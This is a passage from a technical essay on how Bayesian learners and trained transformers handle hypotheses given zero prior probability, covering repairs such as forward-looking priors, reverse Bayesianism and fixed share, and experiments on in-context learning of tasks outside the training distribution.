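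The hybrid learner looks safer, provided its catch-all has a definite prior, because that prior limits the total probability it can assign to new hypotheses. Suppose the coin is fair, the learner's list includes that hypothesis, and the catch-all has a prior of 1/2. The learner gives successive new hypotheses priors of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which never add up to more than 1/2. Someone designs each new hypothesis to fit the past tosses. Each one assigns probability 1 to the whole record so far, a 90% chance to heads on the next toss, and a 50% chance to heads on every toss after that.

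The fair-coin hypothesis gives any record of n tosses a probability of only 1/2ⁿ, so a longer wait before adding a hypothesis can make up for its small prior. The tenth added hypothesis has a prior of 1/2,048. If at least 13 tosses have passed since the ninth was added, the tenth's posterior is above two thirds, and the learner's forecast for heads is above 0.76. The same happens with the eleventh after a slightly longer wait, and so on without end.

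This is puzzling because the true hypothesis keeps a positive prior throughout, and such a "grain of truth" is supposed to guarantee merging. Sterkenburg and de Heide explain that the guarantee applies to a learner that had the whole list of hypotheses from the start, which this learner did not. Each added hypothesis gets credit for "predicting" tosses that had already happened, but that credit does not improve the forecasts the learner had made of those tosses.

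They therefore multiply together the forecasts the learner actually made for each toss, which gives a single probability for any run of data. In the example, whenever the learner adds a new hypothesis and the next toss lands tails, it had given tails a probability below 1/4, while the true hypothesis gave it 1/2. Each such toss at least halves the ratio of the learner's probability for the data to the true hypothesis's probability. If this keeps happening, the ratio shrinks to zero, so the forecasts contain no fixed grain of truth.

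### Judging newcomers only on later data

Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair, which they call forward-looking, keeps the catch-all's definite prior but changes how the learner treats old data. The learner assumes that each new hypothesis would have predicted the past exactly as well as the learner itself did. The new hypothesis's posterior when it is added therefore equals its prior. It can gain weight only through good forecasts from then on, so a hypothesis that merely reproduces past data gets no advantage.

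To see why this works, suppose the catch-all's prior is τ₀ before a newcomer arrives and τ₁ afterwards. The older hypotheses had a total prior of 1 − τ₀, and the list now has a total of 1 − τ₁, so the newcomer's arrival leaves the older hypotheses with a fraction (1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ₁) of their weight. The next arrival leaves them with (1 − τ₁)/(1 − τ₂) of that. When we multiply these fractions together, everything in the middle cancels:

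(1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ₁) × (1 − τ₁)/(1 − τ₂) × … × (1 − τₙ₋₁)/(1 − τₙ) = (1 − τ₀)/(1 − τₙ) ≥ 1 − τ₀.

So adding new hypotheses, however many, can never reduce the older ones to less than 1 − τ₀ of their weight. Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.05 just after it is added, and the catch-all's prior is then 0.5. From then on, the learner's successive forecasts give any run of data at least 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 times its true probability. The learner's extra log loss is therefore at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, and its forecasts for the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

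A cruder repair that also works is to cap the weight the silent learner gives new hypotheses. It can still choose posteriors freely as long as no new hypothesis gets more than c, where c is below 1, and all new hypotheses together get no more than d over time. The older hypotheses then keep at least e^(−d/(1 − c)) of their weight. If c is 0.2 and d is 1, they keep at least about 29%.

The guarantee applies only once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. The learner's forecasts of the next observation then come to merge weakly with the truth. This holds for any fixed way of generating hypotheses from the data, including one designed to mislead. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the forecasts also merge strongly, but they have not proved it. They also don't explain how anyone comes up with the true hypothesis.

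The repair also has a drawback. In the food inspector's case, it prevents her from counting the five positive tests in favour of contaminated strips. If she gives contamination a posterior of 0.01 and a careless kitchen nearly all the rest, she has to order more dishes. Each further positive multiplies the odds of contamination against a careless kitchen by five, so after three more they are about 125 to 99. One defence is that the five results led her to think of the hypothesis, so using them to support it would count them twice. But contaminated strips are a familiar hazard that anyone could describe without seeing the results. The forward-looking rule discards some good evidence because it applies the same restriction to this hypothesis as to one that copied the record.

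### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists studying choice have arrived at something very like the silent rule. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) model a person who chooses between acts without being sure of their consequences. A state specifies the consequence of every act, so with two acts and two consequences there are four conceivable states. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are nine, and if they discover a third act instead, there are eight.

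A person can also give a conceivable state probability zero and later find that it is possible. Karni and Vierø mention the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors didn't know that the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water, so they didn't think their precaution could help spread the disease.

After any of these discoveries, Karni and Vierø's rule gives probability to the new states by scaling down the probabilities of all the old states by the same factor, which preserves their ratios. This is the reverse of conditioning, which removes states and scales up the rest. The rule can therefore raise a probability from exactly zero.

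Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. The main ones are that a discovery doesn't change how a person ranks lotteries with known odds, or how they choose between acts that differ only in the old states. These assumptions don't determine how much probability the new states get, but Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine the prior either. Karni and Vierø (2014) later model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states.

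Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that rationality always requires a person to keep the old ratios between the probabilities of possibilities they had already considered. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. The suggestion makes an affair less probable relative to their just being friends, although you had thought of both possibilities before.

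In another example, a cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language. You realise that the language might be easy or difficult, and that the owner probably prefers easy films. If you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely than before. Suppose you had thought the two genres equally likely. If you now think there is an 80% chance that the language is easy, and that 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, your probability for a thriller should rise from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

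A defender could say that in each case you first add the new possibility without changing the old ratios, and then revise your probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson think this is ad hoc, since nothing happens between the two steps that would explain the revision. That seems right. But they allow that the rule of keeping the old ratios may be defensible when the new hypotheses are incompatible with the old ones, as in Wenmackers and Romeijn's theory. For example, a coin can't have two different biases. Adding a bias of 0.7 to the list doesn't change the probability of heads given a bias of 0.3 or 0.5, so it gives no reason to change the ratio between those two hypotheses. It does change the overall probability of heads on the next toss, because that depends on the whole list.

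### Changing the prior after a surprise

In 2012 the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule that, unlike these, determines when a learner should look for a new hypothesis. The learner has several priors, gives each a weight, and normally uses only the one with the highest weight. As long as the evidence has a probability above a threshold, ε, under its current prior, the learner conditions in the ordinary way. If the probability is ε or lower, it multiplies each prior's weight by the probability that prior gave to the evidence, picks the prior with the highest result, and conditions that prior on the evidence.

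Suppose the learner's favourite prior is the one in the coin table, which puts 0.5 each on biases of 0.3 and 0.5. This prior has a weight of 0.99, a uniform prior over all biases has the other 0.01, and ε is 0.001. The learner then finds out that a coin landed heads at least 70 times in 100 tosses. The favourite prior gave this result a probability of about 0.00002, which is below ε, so the learner reconsiders. The uniform prior gave it a probability of 31/101, or about 0.31. The new scores are 0.99 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.00002 for the favourite prior and 0.01 × 0.31 ≈ 0.003 for the uniform prior, so the learner switches to the uniform prior and can now converge on a bias of 0.7.

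If ε is zero, the learner switches only when the evidence had probability zero, which is where Bayes' rule gives no answer. If ε is positive, the result depends heavily on how the learner describes the evidence. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so a learner with a larger ε that applied the test to exact sequences would switch whatever the outcome.

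Ortoleva's learner recovers from a zero in the prior it was using, but not from one that all its priors share. In effect it had a broader prior all along and ignored most of it until something surprising happened. An ordinary Bayesian that averaged the two priors, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, would also have moved to the uniform one. The rule therefore better describes someone who returns to a neglected theory than someone who thinks of a new one.

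The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that good Bayesian practice already includes a step outside Bayes' rule. After fitting a model, a statistician uses it to simulate new data sets and compares them with the real one. If the real data look very different from the simulations, the statistician concludes that something is wrong with the model and builds another. This procedure does not use the model's posterior probability. Gelman and Shalizi compare the procedure to how scientists test a theory by its predictions.

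This kind of check would catch the mistake in the coin table. When 100 tosses of a fair coin are simulated, 70 or more land heads in only about 4 out of 100,000 simulations. The statistician can discover this without having thought of a bias of 0.7 or any other alternative.

But the check finds only the faults that the statistician looks for. A coin that alternated perfectly between heads and tails would pass a check on the number of heads but fail one on the longest run of heads. A failed check also doesn't determine what the new model should be or how probable it is, so the statistician still needs something like the open-minded rules. Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest combining the check with these rules, so that a learner adds hypotheses only when its current ones fit the data badly.

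### Algorithms that share weight between predictors

Computer scientists who study online learning have a more mechanical answer. They want to combine the forecasts of several predictors and do nearly as well as the best of them, without assuming that any of them is true. In 1998 Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published an algorithm for this called fixed share. After each ordinary Bayesian update, every predictor gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and the algorithm divides this equally among the others. If there are N predictors and the update leaves predictor i with weight vᵢ, its new weight is

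(1 − α) × vᵢ + α × (1 − vᵢ)/(N − 1).

The second term is positive even if vᵢ is zero. With the priors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 from the coin table and α = 0.01, the hypothesis that the bias is 0.7 has a weight of 0.005 after the first toss. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, this hypothesis typically overtakes the fair-coin hypothesis within a few dozen tosses.

The algorithm is mainly meant to cope with change. Suppose an ordinary Bayesian gives the three biases equal priors and watches a fair coin for 1,000 tosses. The odds of 0.7 against 0.5 fall to about 10⁻³⁸, which is effectively zero. If the coin is then replaced by one with a bias of 0.7, the learner needs around 1,060 more tosses before the two hypotheses are equally probable. Fixed share keeps every predictor's weight at or above 0.005, so a learner using it again needs only a few dozen tosses.

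Fixed share makes the same forecasts as an ordinary Bayesian whose hypotheses are sequences of predictors, such as "0.5 for the first 1,000 tosses and 0.7 after that", and whose prior gives a probability α of switching at each step. In the coin table, this prior gives zero probability only to sequences that start with a bias of 0.7. Sequences that switch to 0.7 at the second toss have a positive prior probability, which conditioning on the tosses can raise.

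The interpretation also gives a limit on the extra log loss. If the predictors start with equal weights, a learner's total loss over n observations exceeds that of any sequence of predictors with k switches by at most

log₂ N + k × log₂((N − 1)/α) + (n − 1 − k) × log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits.

With three predictors, one switch in 1,000 tosses and α = 0.01, this comes to about 24 bits.

The disadvantage is that bad predictors keep getting weight too. In the coin example, the other two biases always have at least 1% of the weight between them, so the learner can never forecast heads with a probability above 0.697, however long it watches a coin with a bias of 0.7. It could instead reduce α over time. If the values of α have a finite sum (for instance 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), the true hypothesis always keeps some fixed fraction of its weight and the forecasts converge. But the purpose of sharing weight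 was to help the learner notice late changes, and reducing α makes it slower to do so.

Fixed share can recover only predictors already on the list. To add new ones, online learning researchers treat each new predictor as a specialist that abstained until it was added, and so was neither right nor wrong about the earlier data. Sterkenburg and de Heide took the main idea of their repair from this work and credit that idea to Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk.

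### The charge of incoherence

One objection to all these methods is that they give up what made Bayesian learning principled. A learner that can add any hypotheses with any weights can apparently justify any conclusion. Karni and Vierø reply that the choice of the original prior was just as free. This is only partly convincing, because a learner chooses its original prior before seeing the data and can't adjust it later to reach a particular conclusion. Fixing the total weight of the added hypotheses in advance is a better reply, because it limits how much damage the later choices can do.

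The other objection is that a bookmaker could exploit such a learner. The philosopher David Lewis showed that if a learner plans to revise its probabilities other than by conditioning, a bookmaker who knows the plan can make a Dutch book against it. For example, suppose a learner is certain that a coin is fair, but plans to add the hypothesis that it has two heads, with a posterior of 0.2, if the first toss lands heads. After that toss, its probability for a second head would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

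- Before the first toss, the bookmaker pays the learner 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the second toss lands heads. They agree to cancel the sale if the first toss lands tails.
- They also bet 5p on the first toss, with the learner taking heads.
- If the first toss lands heads, the learner wins 5p. It now values the ticket at 60p, so the bookmaker sells it back at that price. The learner has lost 10p on the ticket and 5p overall.
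- If the first toss lands tails, the sale is off and the learner loses its 5p bet.

The learner considers every one of these deals fair when it makes it, yet it loses 5p whatever happens.

This is a good argument against planning to revise in this way. A learner that already knows it will take the two-headed coin seriously after one head should give that hypothesis a nonzero prior now. But the argument requires the bookmaker to know the learner's plan, and a learner has no plan for a theory it hasn't thought of. The inspector couldn't have quoted odds on contaminated strips before she thought of them, and the bookmaker couldn't have arranged the bets unless he had thought of them first. The philosopher Colin Howson answered the charge of inconsistency over time with "so what?" He took Bayesianism to be a theory of how to get from the probabilities before a test to those after it.

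Sterkenburg and de Heide's analysis suggests a further reply. They grant that an open-minded learner can be incoherent over time, because its forecasts for distant events ignore hypotheses it hasn't yet added. But its successive forecasts for the *next* observation together always define a single probability distribution. If the learner bets only on the next observation, at the odds it gives at the time, its expected total winnings under that distribution are zero, so no finite series of such bets can guarantee it a loss. The bookmaker's strategy in the example falls outside this result because it requires a bet on the second toss before the first has landed.

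## Two views of the prior a trained network has

The rules for adding hypotheses assume a learner with an explicit list of them. A trained neural network has only an effective prior, and two main accounts describe where it comes from. In the first account, the prior comes from the pretraining distribution, so a task that could not occur in training has probability zero. In the second, the architecture and training procedure also shape the prior and can leave some probability on tasks that the training data excluded.

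### The forecast that minimises training loss

Suppose researchers train a transformer on coin tosses. For each training sequence, they pick a coin at random, toss it many times, and train the network to predict each toss from the earlier ones, without giving it the coin's bias. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, call a transformer trained on such data "Bayes-filtered". Each coin is a task, and the prior over tasks is the probability of picking each coin.

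Training reduces the network's average log loss. Let P be the pretraining distribution, x the tosses so far and y the next toss. If the network gives y the probability Q(y | x), its expected loss after x is

Σ P(y | x) × log₂(1/Q(y | x)) = Σ P(y | x) × log₂(1/P(y | x)) + D(P‖Q).

The first term on the right is the same for every network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. So the lowest possible loss comes from forecasting with P(y | x) itself. That is also the Bayesian forecast, because the tosses came from a task t that the researchers picked at random:

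P(y | x) = Σ P(t | x) × P(y | t, x), where P(t | x) = P(t) × P(x | t) / P(x).

The sum runs over the tasks, and the second formula is Bayes' rule. If P(t) is zero, the posterior of task t is zero whatever the tosses were, so the task contributes nothing to the forecast.

For example, suppose half the training coins have a bias of 0.3 and half have a bias of 0.5, as in the coin table's prior. After one head, the posteriors are 0.375 and 0.625, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.375 × 0.3 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.425. A network that forecast 0.5 would have an average loss 0.016 bits higher. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the best forecast is just under 0.5, and no run of heads can raise it above 0.5.

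A similar argument applies to networks that estimate a number and are penalised for their squared error. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, show that the best estimate is then the posterior mean. They split the network's expected error into the Bayes gap, which is the network's average squared distance from the posterior mean, and the posterior variance, which is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect Bayesian.

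These derivations describe an ideal network. Aswadi and colleagues point out that a real one matches the Bayesian forecast exactly only with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation. The derivations also apply only to prompts that could occur in training. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) note in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that the pretraining distribution doesn't determine the forecast after any other prompt. Suppose every training coin has either two heads or two tails. A prompt with one head and one tail never occurs, so the network can forecast anything after it without increasing its training loss. Bayes' rule is also undefined after this prompt, because the prompt had probability zero.

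### Evidence from tasks within the pretraining distribution

Small transformers come close to the ideal on tasks like those in their training. Aswadi and colleagues trained one on tosses of coins whose biases they drew uniformly from 0 to 1, then had it generate long sequences. With an empty prompt, the proportion of 1s in each sequence is a sample from the network's effective prior, and these samples closely followed the uniform prior used in training. With a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the samples closely followed the exact posterior. This is stronger evidence than accurate forecasts of the next toss, because posteriors with different shapes can have the same mean and therefore give the same forecast.

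Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how much a network's prior affects its loss. They trained one transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They tested both on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 forecasts, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For two exact Bayesian learners with the same priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

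Small and larger networks performed differently on a harder problem. Each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden values that changed independently of each other, and the code linking symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, a Bayesian learner given this general structure lost 0.038 bits per symbol more than a predictor given full information about the sequence. This excess loss was about 0.040 bits for networks with eight layers and more training. For two-layer networks, it was 0.134 and 0.143 bits in two runs, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian learner that didn't model the pairs. So the small networks performed roughly as if they had a wider and less informative prior than the one used in training. Feder and Urbanke caution that a matching loss doesn't prove the network calculates a posterior. Their largest network also had only 26 million weights.

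Wakayama and Suzuki prove a bound on the Bayes gap that shrinks as the number and length of the training prompts increase. A larger network can approximate the posterior mean more closely but needs more training data, so enlarging the network can either lower or raise the bound. They also show that, when training mixes several types of task, the posterior concentrates on the right type exponentially fast as examples accumulate. These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the proof covers only a simplified transformer that gives every example in the prompt equal weight. It also assumes that training finds the best available parameters and that the test tasks come from the same mixture as the training tasks.

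Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, found a systematic departure from Bayes' rule. Their transformers estimate many hidden rates at once from one count each, as an insurer might estimate every driver's accident rate from a single year of claims. The rates come from an unknown distribution, which the network has to infer from the counts as a whole. When training used only 2, 5 or 10 such distributions, so that the exact Bayesian answer was easy to calculate, the network's estimates were very close to it. But when Cannella and colleagues trained a network on n counts and tested it on a larger number, m, its estimates matched a tempered posterior instead:

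posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^(n/m).

The exponent is below 1, so the network gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule would. This happens because this type of transformer has no information about the order of its inputs, and its output depends only on the proportion of each count. It therefore gives the same estimates for a list of counts as for the same list repeated twice. The network gives a list of any length only as much weight as n counts.

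A network that treated coins in this way could fail to recover a hypothesis with a tiny but nonzero prior, however much evidence it saw. Suppose its training sequences had 100 tosses, and its effective prior for a bias of 0.7 is one in a million. After 140 heads in 200 tosses, ordinary conditioning would raise that probability to 0.97. The tempered posterior is only 0.0074, the same as after 70 heads in 100, and it will stay there as long as the proportion of heads remains 70%. Tempering, like ordinary conditioning, cannot raise a prior of exactly zero.

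### What counts as having probability zero in training

Even on the first view, a network can succeed on some tasks it never met. Cannella and colleagues generate each training distribution by choosing a limited number of possible rates and giving them random weights, so they never train on a smooth distribution. They prove that the Bayesian estimator for this prior still has a small error on every distribution of rates within a fixed range, and that its extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The estimator works because the prior is "thick", meaning that it puts enough probability near every possible truth. Thickness is much like Schwartz's condition, under which a learner can converge on a truth that had zero prior probability.

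The answer also depends on what counts as the pretraining distribution. Researchers often draw a fixed set of tasks from a continuous distribution and reuse them throughout training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) distinguishes a memorising Bayesian predictor, whose prior is discrete and covers only the tasks in the set, from a generalising one, whose prior is the continuous distribution they came from. If a network trains on 20 coins with biases drawn evenly from 0 to 1, a new coin's bias almost certainly has prior probability zero under both. But the generalising predictor can learn that bias, while the memorising predictor can only settle on the closest of the 20.

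Strictly speaking, only the memorising predictor minimises the loss on those 20 coins. According to *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026), experiments by Raventós and colleagues indicate that the variety of training tasks determines which prior a network follows.

If networks do inherit their priors from the data, designers can apply Cromwell's rule by widening the pretraining distribution. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) find that distributions with heavier tails, which produce extreme tasks more often, make it easier for a network to identify the right task when conditions change. But these distributions also make the network generalise worse when training data are limited.

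### The prior in a network's random weights

The second view starts from the fact that training hardly penalises some departures from the Bayesian forecast. For the network trained on biases of 0.3 and 0.5, only about one training sequence in 50,000 has at least 70 heads in 100 tosses. If the network forecast 0.7 instead of 0.5 after all such runs, its expected loss on the next toss would be 0.126 bits higher in those cases, but only about 0.0000025 bits higher averaged over all training sequences. Finite training may well leave an error that small uncorrected, in which case the network's forecasts after such runs depend on its architecture, initial weights and training procedure.

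One way to describe these influences is to ask what a network does before training. Fix an architecture, draw the weights at random, and record which function the network computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. The prior probability of a function f is the probability that random weights produce it:

P(f) = (number of weight settings that produce f) / (number of weight settings).

If the weights have finitely many possible values, all equally likely, the prior over weights is uniform. The prior over functions can still be very uneven, because many weight settings can produce the same function.

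The architecture provides a prior over whole input–output rules, whereas the pretraining distribution is a prior over tasks. Feder and Urbanke connect the two. A transformer's rule turns any prompt into a forecast, and one such rule gives the Bayesian forecast for the pretraining distribution. The network has to find that rule during pretraining, starting from the architecture's prior. It then has to infer the task from each prompt, starting from the prior over tasks.

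A network may stop at a simpler rule that fits the training data nearly as well. If every coin has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, a general rule that assumes a uniform prior over all biases adds only about 2.3 bits of loss over 256 tosses, or 0.009 bits per toss, compared with a rule that knows the two biases. Feder and Urbanke's network trained for long enough to remove that extra loss. A network with less training might keep the general rule, and its effective prior over coins would then be wider than that of its training data.

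### Discrete networks and simple functions

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) works out the prior over functions for a network small enough to analyse fully. The network takes n on/off switches as input and outputs 0 or 1. Each weight between an input and a hidden unit is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit detects a pattern such as "switch 1 is on and switch 3 is off", and the output unit indicates whether any pattern is present (or, in some networks, whether none is). The complexity of a function is the smallest number of switch conditions needed to write it in this form.

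With four switches there are 65,536 possible functions. Mingard drew 100 million random sets of weights and found all but 631 of these functions, with the simplest ones appearing far more often than most complex ones. The missing functions still have nonzero probability. The narrowest network that can express every function has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ weight settings, so each function has a probability of at least one in that number. But a probability that small may be far too low for a search to find the function.

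This bias affected what the network learned in training. Mingard trained a network on up to 96 of the 128 possible settings of seven switches, using an algorithm that approximates Bayesian sampling. The targets were parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of certain switches are on. The network eventually learned parity over up to four switches. For six or seven switches, its accuracy on new inputs never rose above chance, although it had enough hidden units to express the right answer. With seven switches, more training data lowered that accuracy.

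Regularisation can strengthen the preference for simple functions. Weight decay, a common form, penalises large weights. In Mingard's network it multiplies the posterior of a function with complexity K by roughly e^(−λK), where λ is the penalty's strength. Parity over four switches has a complexity of 32 and parity over seven has 448, so with λ = 0.01 the factors are about 0.73 and 0.01. Weight decay improved accuracy on the simpler parity functions but not on the most complex ones.

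Mingard's continuous networks provide better evidence that the prior itself is responsible. In one type of network, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions, and the trained networks generalise worse on simple targets. The preference needs to be very strong because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the network with the widest weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to outweigh the number of complex ones.

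These results concern networks with on–off inputs, which are very different from language models. The prior also depends on the training algorithm. Mingard estimates an effective prior for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights a little at a time. This is the prior a Bayesian would need to reach the same functions about as often as training does. With small adjustments it ranks functions much as random weights do, but with larger ones it can favour its top-ranked functions more strongly.

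### An error bound that survives a change in the data

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a limit on the errors of a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are settings of a network's weights. The result resembles the guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture, in which a hypothesis with weight w limits the learner's extra log loss to log₂(1/w) bits. A single setting of continuous weights has probability zero, so Bushnaq uses a region around it instead. Let w\* be any setting, and let V be the fraction of all settings whose log-probabilities differ from those of w\* by at most ε bits on every possible input. Over N forecasts, the learner's expected total loss is then at most

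log₂(1/V) + Nε + (expected total loss of w\*).

For example, if V is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and ε is 0.001, the learner's extra loss over a million forecasts is at most 2,000 bits, or 0.002 bits per forecast. Setting ε to zero would remove the second term, but V could then be zero, which would make the first term infinite.

The proof assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so the bound still holds if they change completely halfway through. It assumes exact Bayesian updating and a uniform prior over a bounded range of weights, though Bushnaq notes that other priors work too. The bound is useful only if some setting within the range predicts well both before and after the change. It limits only the total extra loss, so all 2,000 bits could come right after the change. It doesn't apply to a deployed network whose weights no longer update, because the learner in the proof keeps conditioning on the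 correct answers.

### Four places where a zero could sit

"The network gave it zero probability" can mean several things, and they have different remedies.

**An output token.** A token is a word or piece of a word. A language model calculates a score, or logit, for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …),

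where zᵢ is its logit. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite text. These probabilities can still be practical zeros. With only two tokens and logits of 10 and −10, the second has a probability of about two in a billion. Exact zeros return if a program rounds a small value down, or blocks a token by setting its logit to minus infinity.

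A **latent task** is the task behind a prompt, such as the coin's bias. Softmax rules out exact zeros for tokens, but a latent task can still have a prior of zero. In the coin table, for example, the learner with priors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives every finite run of tosses a positive probability but never gives any weight to a bias of 0.7.

A task with a positive prior can still have a likelihood of zero. Tong and colleagues mention the Indian English request "please revert with the numbers", in which "revert" means "reply". If training never paired that word with the task of writing a reply, a strict Bayesian who read the request would rule the task out, and no number of examples could restore it. Tong and colleagues assume instead that the network extends its scores smoothly to unfamiliar instructions, so "revert" counts against the right task only by a fixed amount, which enough examples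 can outweigh. They also suggest that a network could carry out a task with zero prior by splitting it into familiar steps, if it has a suitable plan.

If no setting of the weights produces a function, the architecture cannot express it, so its prior probability is exactly zero and training cannot change that. The transformer that Cannella and colleagues studied cannot give different estimates for a list and for the same list repeated twice. Bushnaq makes a similar point about families of polynomials, which fit his definition of a neural network but can't imitate every program. The remedy is to change the architecture, which is rather like adding a hypothesis to a Bayesian's list.

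Sometimes weights that would compute a function exist, but the training procedure doesn't find them with the data and time available, as happened with parity over seven switches. This is a practical zero, which a different algorithm, more computation or a different starting point might overcome.

### What each view predicts for a task outside training

The two views make different predictions about a network trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and then given tosses of a fair coin. If the network has inherited its prior from the training data, it should behave like the misspecified learners discussed earlier, and its forecasts should keep swinging between about 0.2 and 0.8, depending on whether heads or tails are ahead. More tosses shouldn't make the forecasts settle at 0.5. More generally, a network should do well on a new task if training covered tasks close to it, and otherwise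 settle on whichever training task fits best. This view makes no prediction about what a network does after a prompt that could not have occurred in training.

If the network's effective prior is wider than its training data, its forecasts for the fair coin could approach 0.5. On this view, success should depend on how simple a rule can be and still cover both the old tasks and the new one. Architecture and weight decay should also matter, even when the training data stay the same. Longer training on the same narrow set of tasks might make a network worse at new ones, because its forecasts get closer to the ideal for that set.

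The second view is harder to refute, because researchers can often find some prior that fits a network's behaviour after the fact. It yields a prediction only if they estimate the prior independently of the test, for example by sampling random weights, as Mingard did, or by having the network generate data from an empty prompt, as Aswadi and colleagues did.

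## Do transformers learn tasks in the prompt that training gave zero probability?

Separating the two views requires tasks that training left out. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, and several later studies have adapted it. They trained transformers on linear regression problems, in which each answer y is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus random noise. A task is a particular list of weights, w. The prompt contains up to 16 inputs with their answers, all from the same task, and the network predicts each answer from the examples before it.

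Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a normal distribution. They trained only on those M tasks, with fresh inputs and noise every time, so any new task from the same normal distribution almost certainly has prior probability zero under the training distribution. In the main experiments, each input had eight numbers and the noise had a variance of 0.25.

They compared the network with the memorising and generalising predictors. The memorising predictor, whose prior here is uniform over the M training tasks, estimates the weights as

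ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The sum runs over the examples so far, σ² is the variance of the noise, and pᵢ is the posterior probability of task i. The generalising predictor, whose prior is the whole normal distribution, estimates them as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs, y lists the answers and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians know this formula as ridge regression.

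For example, suppose each input is a single number, the training tasks have weights of 1 and −1, the true weight is 0.2, and the first example is x = 1, y = 0.2. The memorising predictor gives the two training tasks posterior probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, so it estimates the weight as 0.66, while ridge regression estimates 0.16. After ten such examples, the memorising predictor's estimate is almost exactly 1 and the ridge estimate is 0.195.

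### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 (2⁶) training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on the tasks it had trained on and badly on new ones. When trained on more tasks, it began to beat that predictor on new ones, and with enough training tasks it nearly matched ridge regression.

The memorising predictor was still not good at new tasks by then. By a rough calculation, even with 2¹⁵ (32,768) training tasks, a typical new task is about 0.9 away from the nearest training task, so the predictor's squared error stays about 0.8 above the noise, however many examples it is given.

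Raventós and colleagues found that the effect of more training on the same tasks depended on the number of tasks. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, more training moved the network towards the memorising predictor. Above the threshold, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor has the lowest training loss. They got the same threshold whether they enlarged the batches or doubled the number of training steps.

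These networks had a higher loss on their training tasks than the memorising predictor, so they departed from the Bayesian answer even on prompts they were trained on. This counts against the view that a network's prior comes simply from its training data.

The threshold also moved when the data stayed the same, as the rival view predicts. Stronger weight decay lowered it but also reduced accuracy. A smaller network had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and adding layers to that network or widening them raised the threshold. For inputs with 8, 16 and 32 numbers, the thresholds were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. The threshold thus grew much more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which grows exponentially with its dimension.

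### Leaving out a whole region

The new tasks in this experiment were scattered among the old ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a vector of ten weights with length 1, and so a point on a sphere. They trained only on tasks within a certain angle of a chosen centre, a region called a spherical cap. Every region outside the cap had a prior probability of exactly zero.

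They trained 12 networks, one on each cap from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, where 180 degrees is the whole sphere. Each prompt had up to 50 examples of a new task drawn from the cap. They then tested each network on tasks in narrow bands at every angle from the cap's centre, up to the opposite pole.

Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap but worse outside it, while those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere. With noise of variance 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

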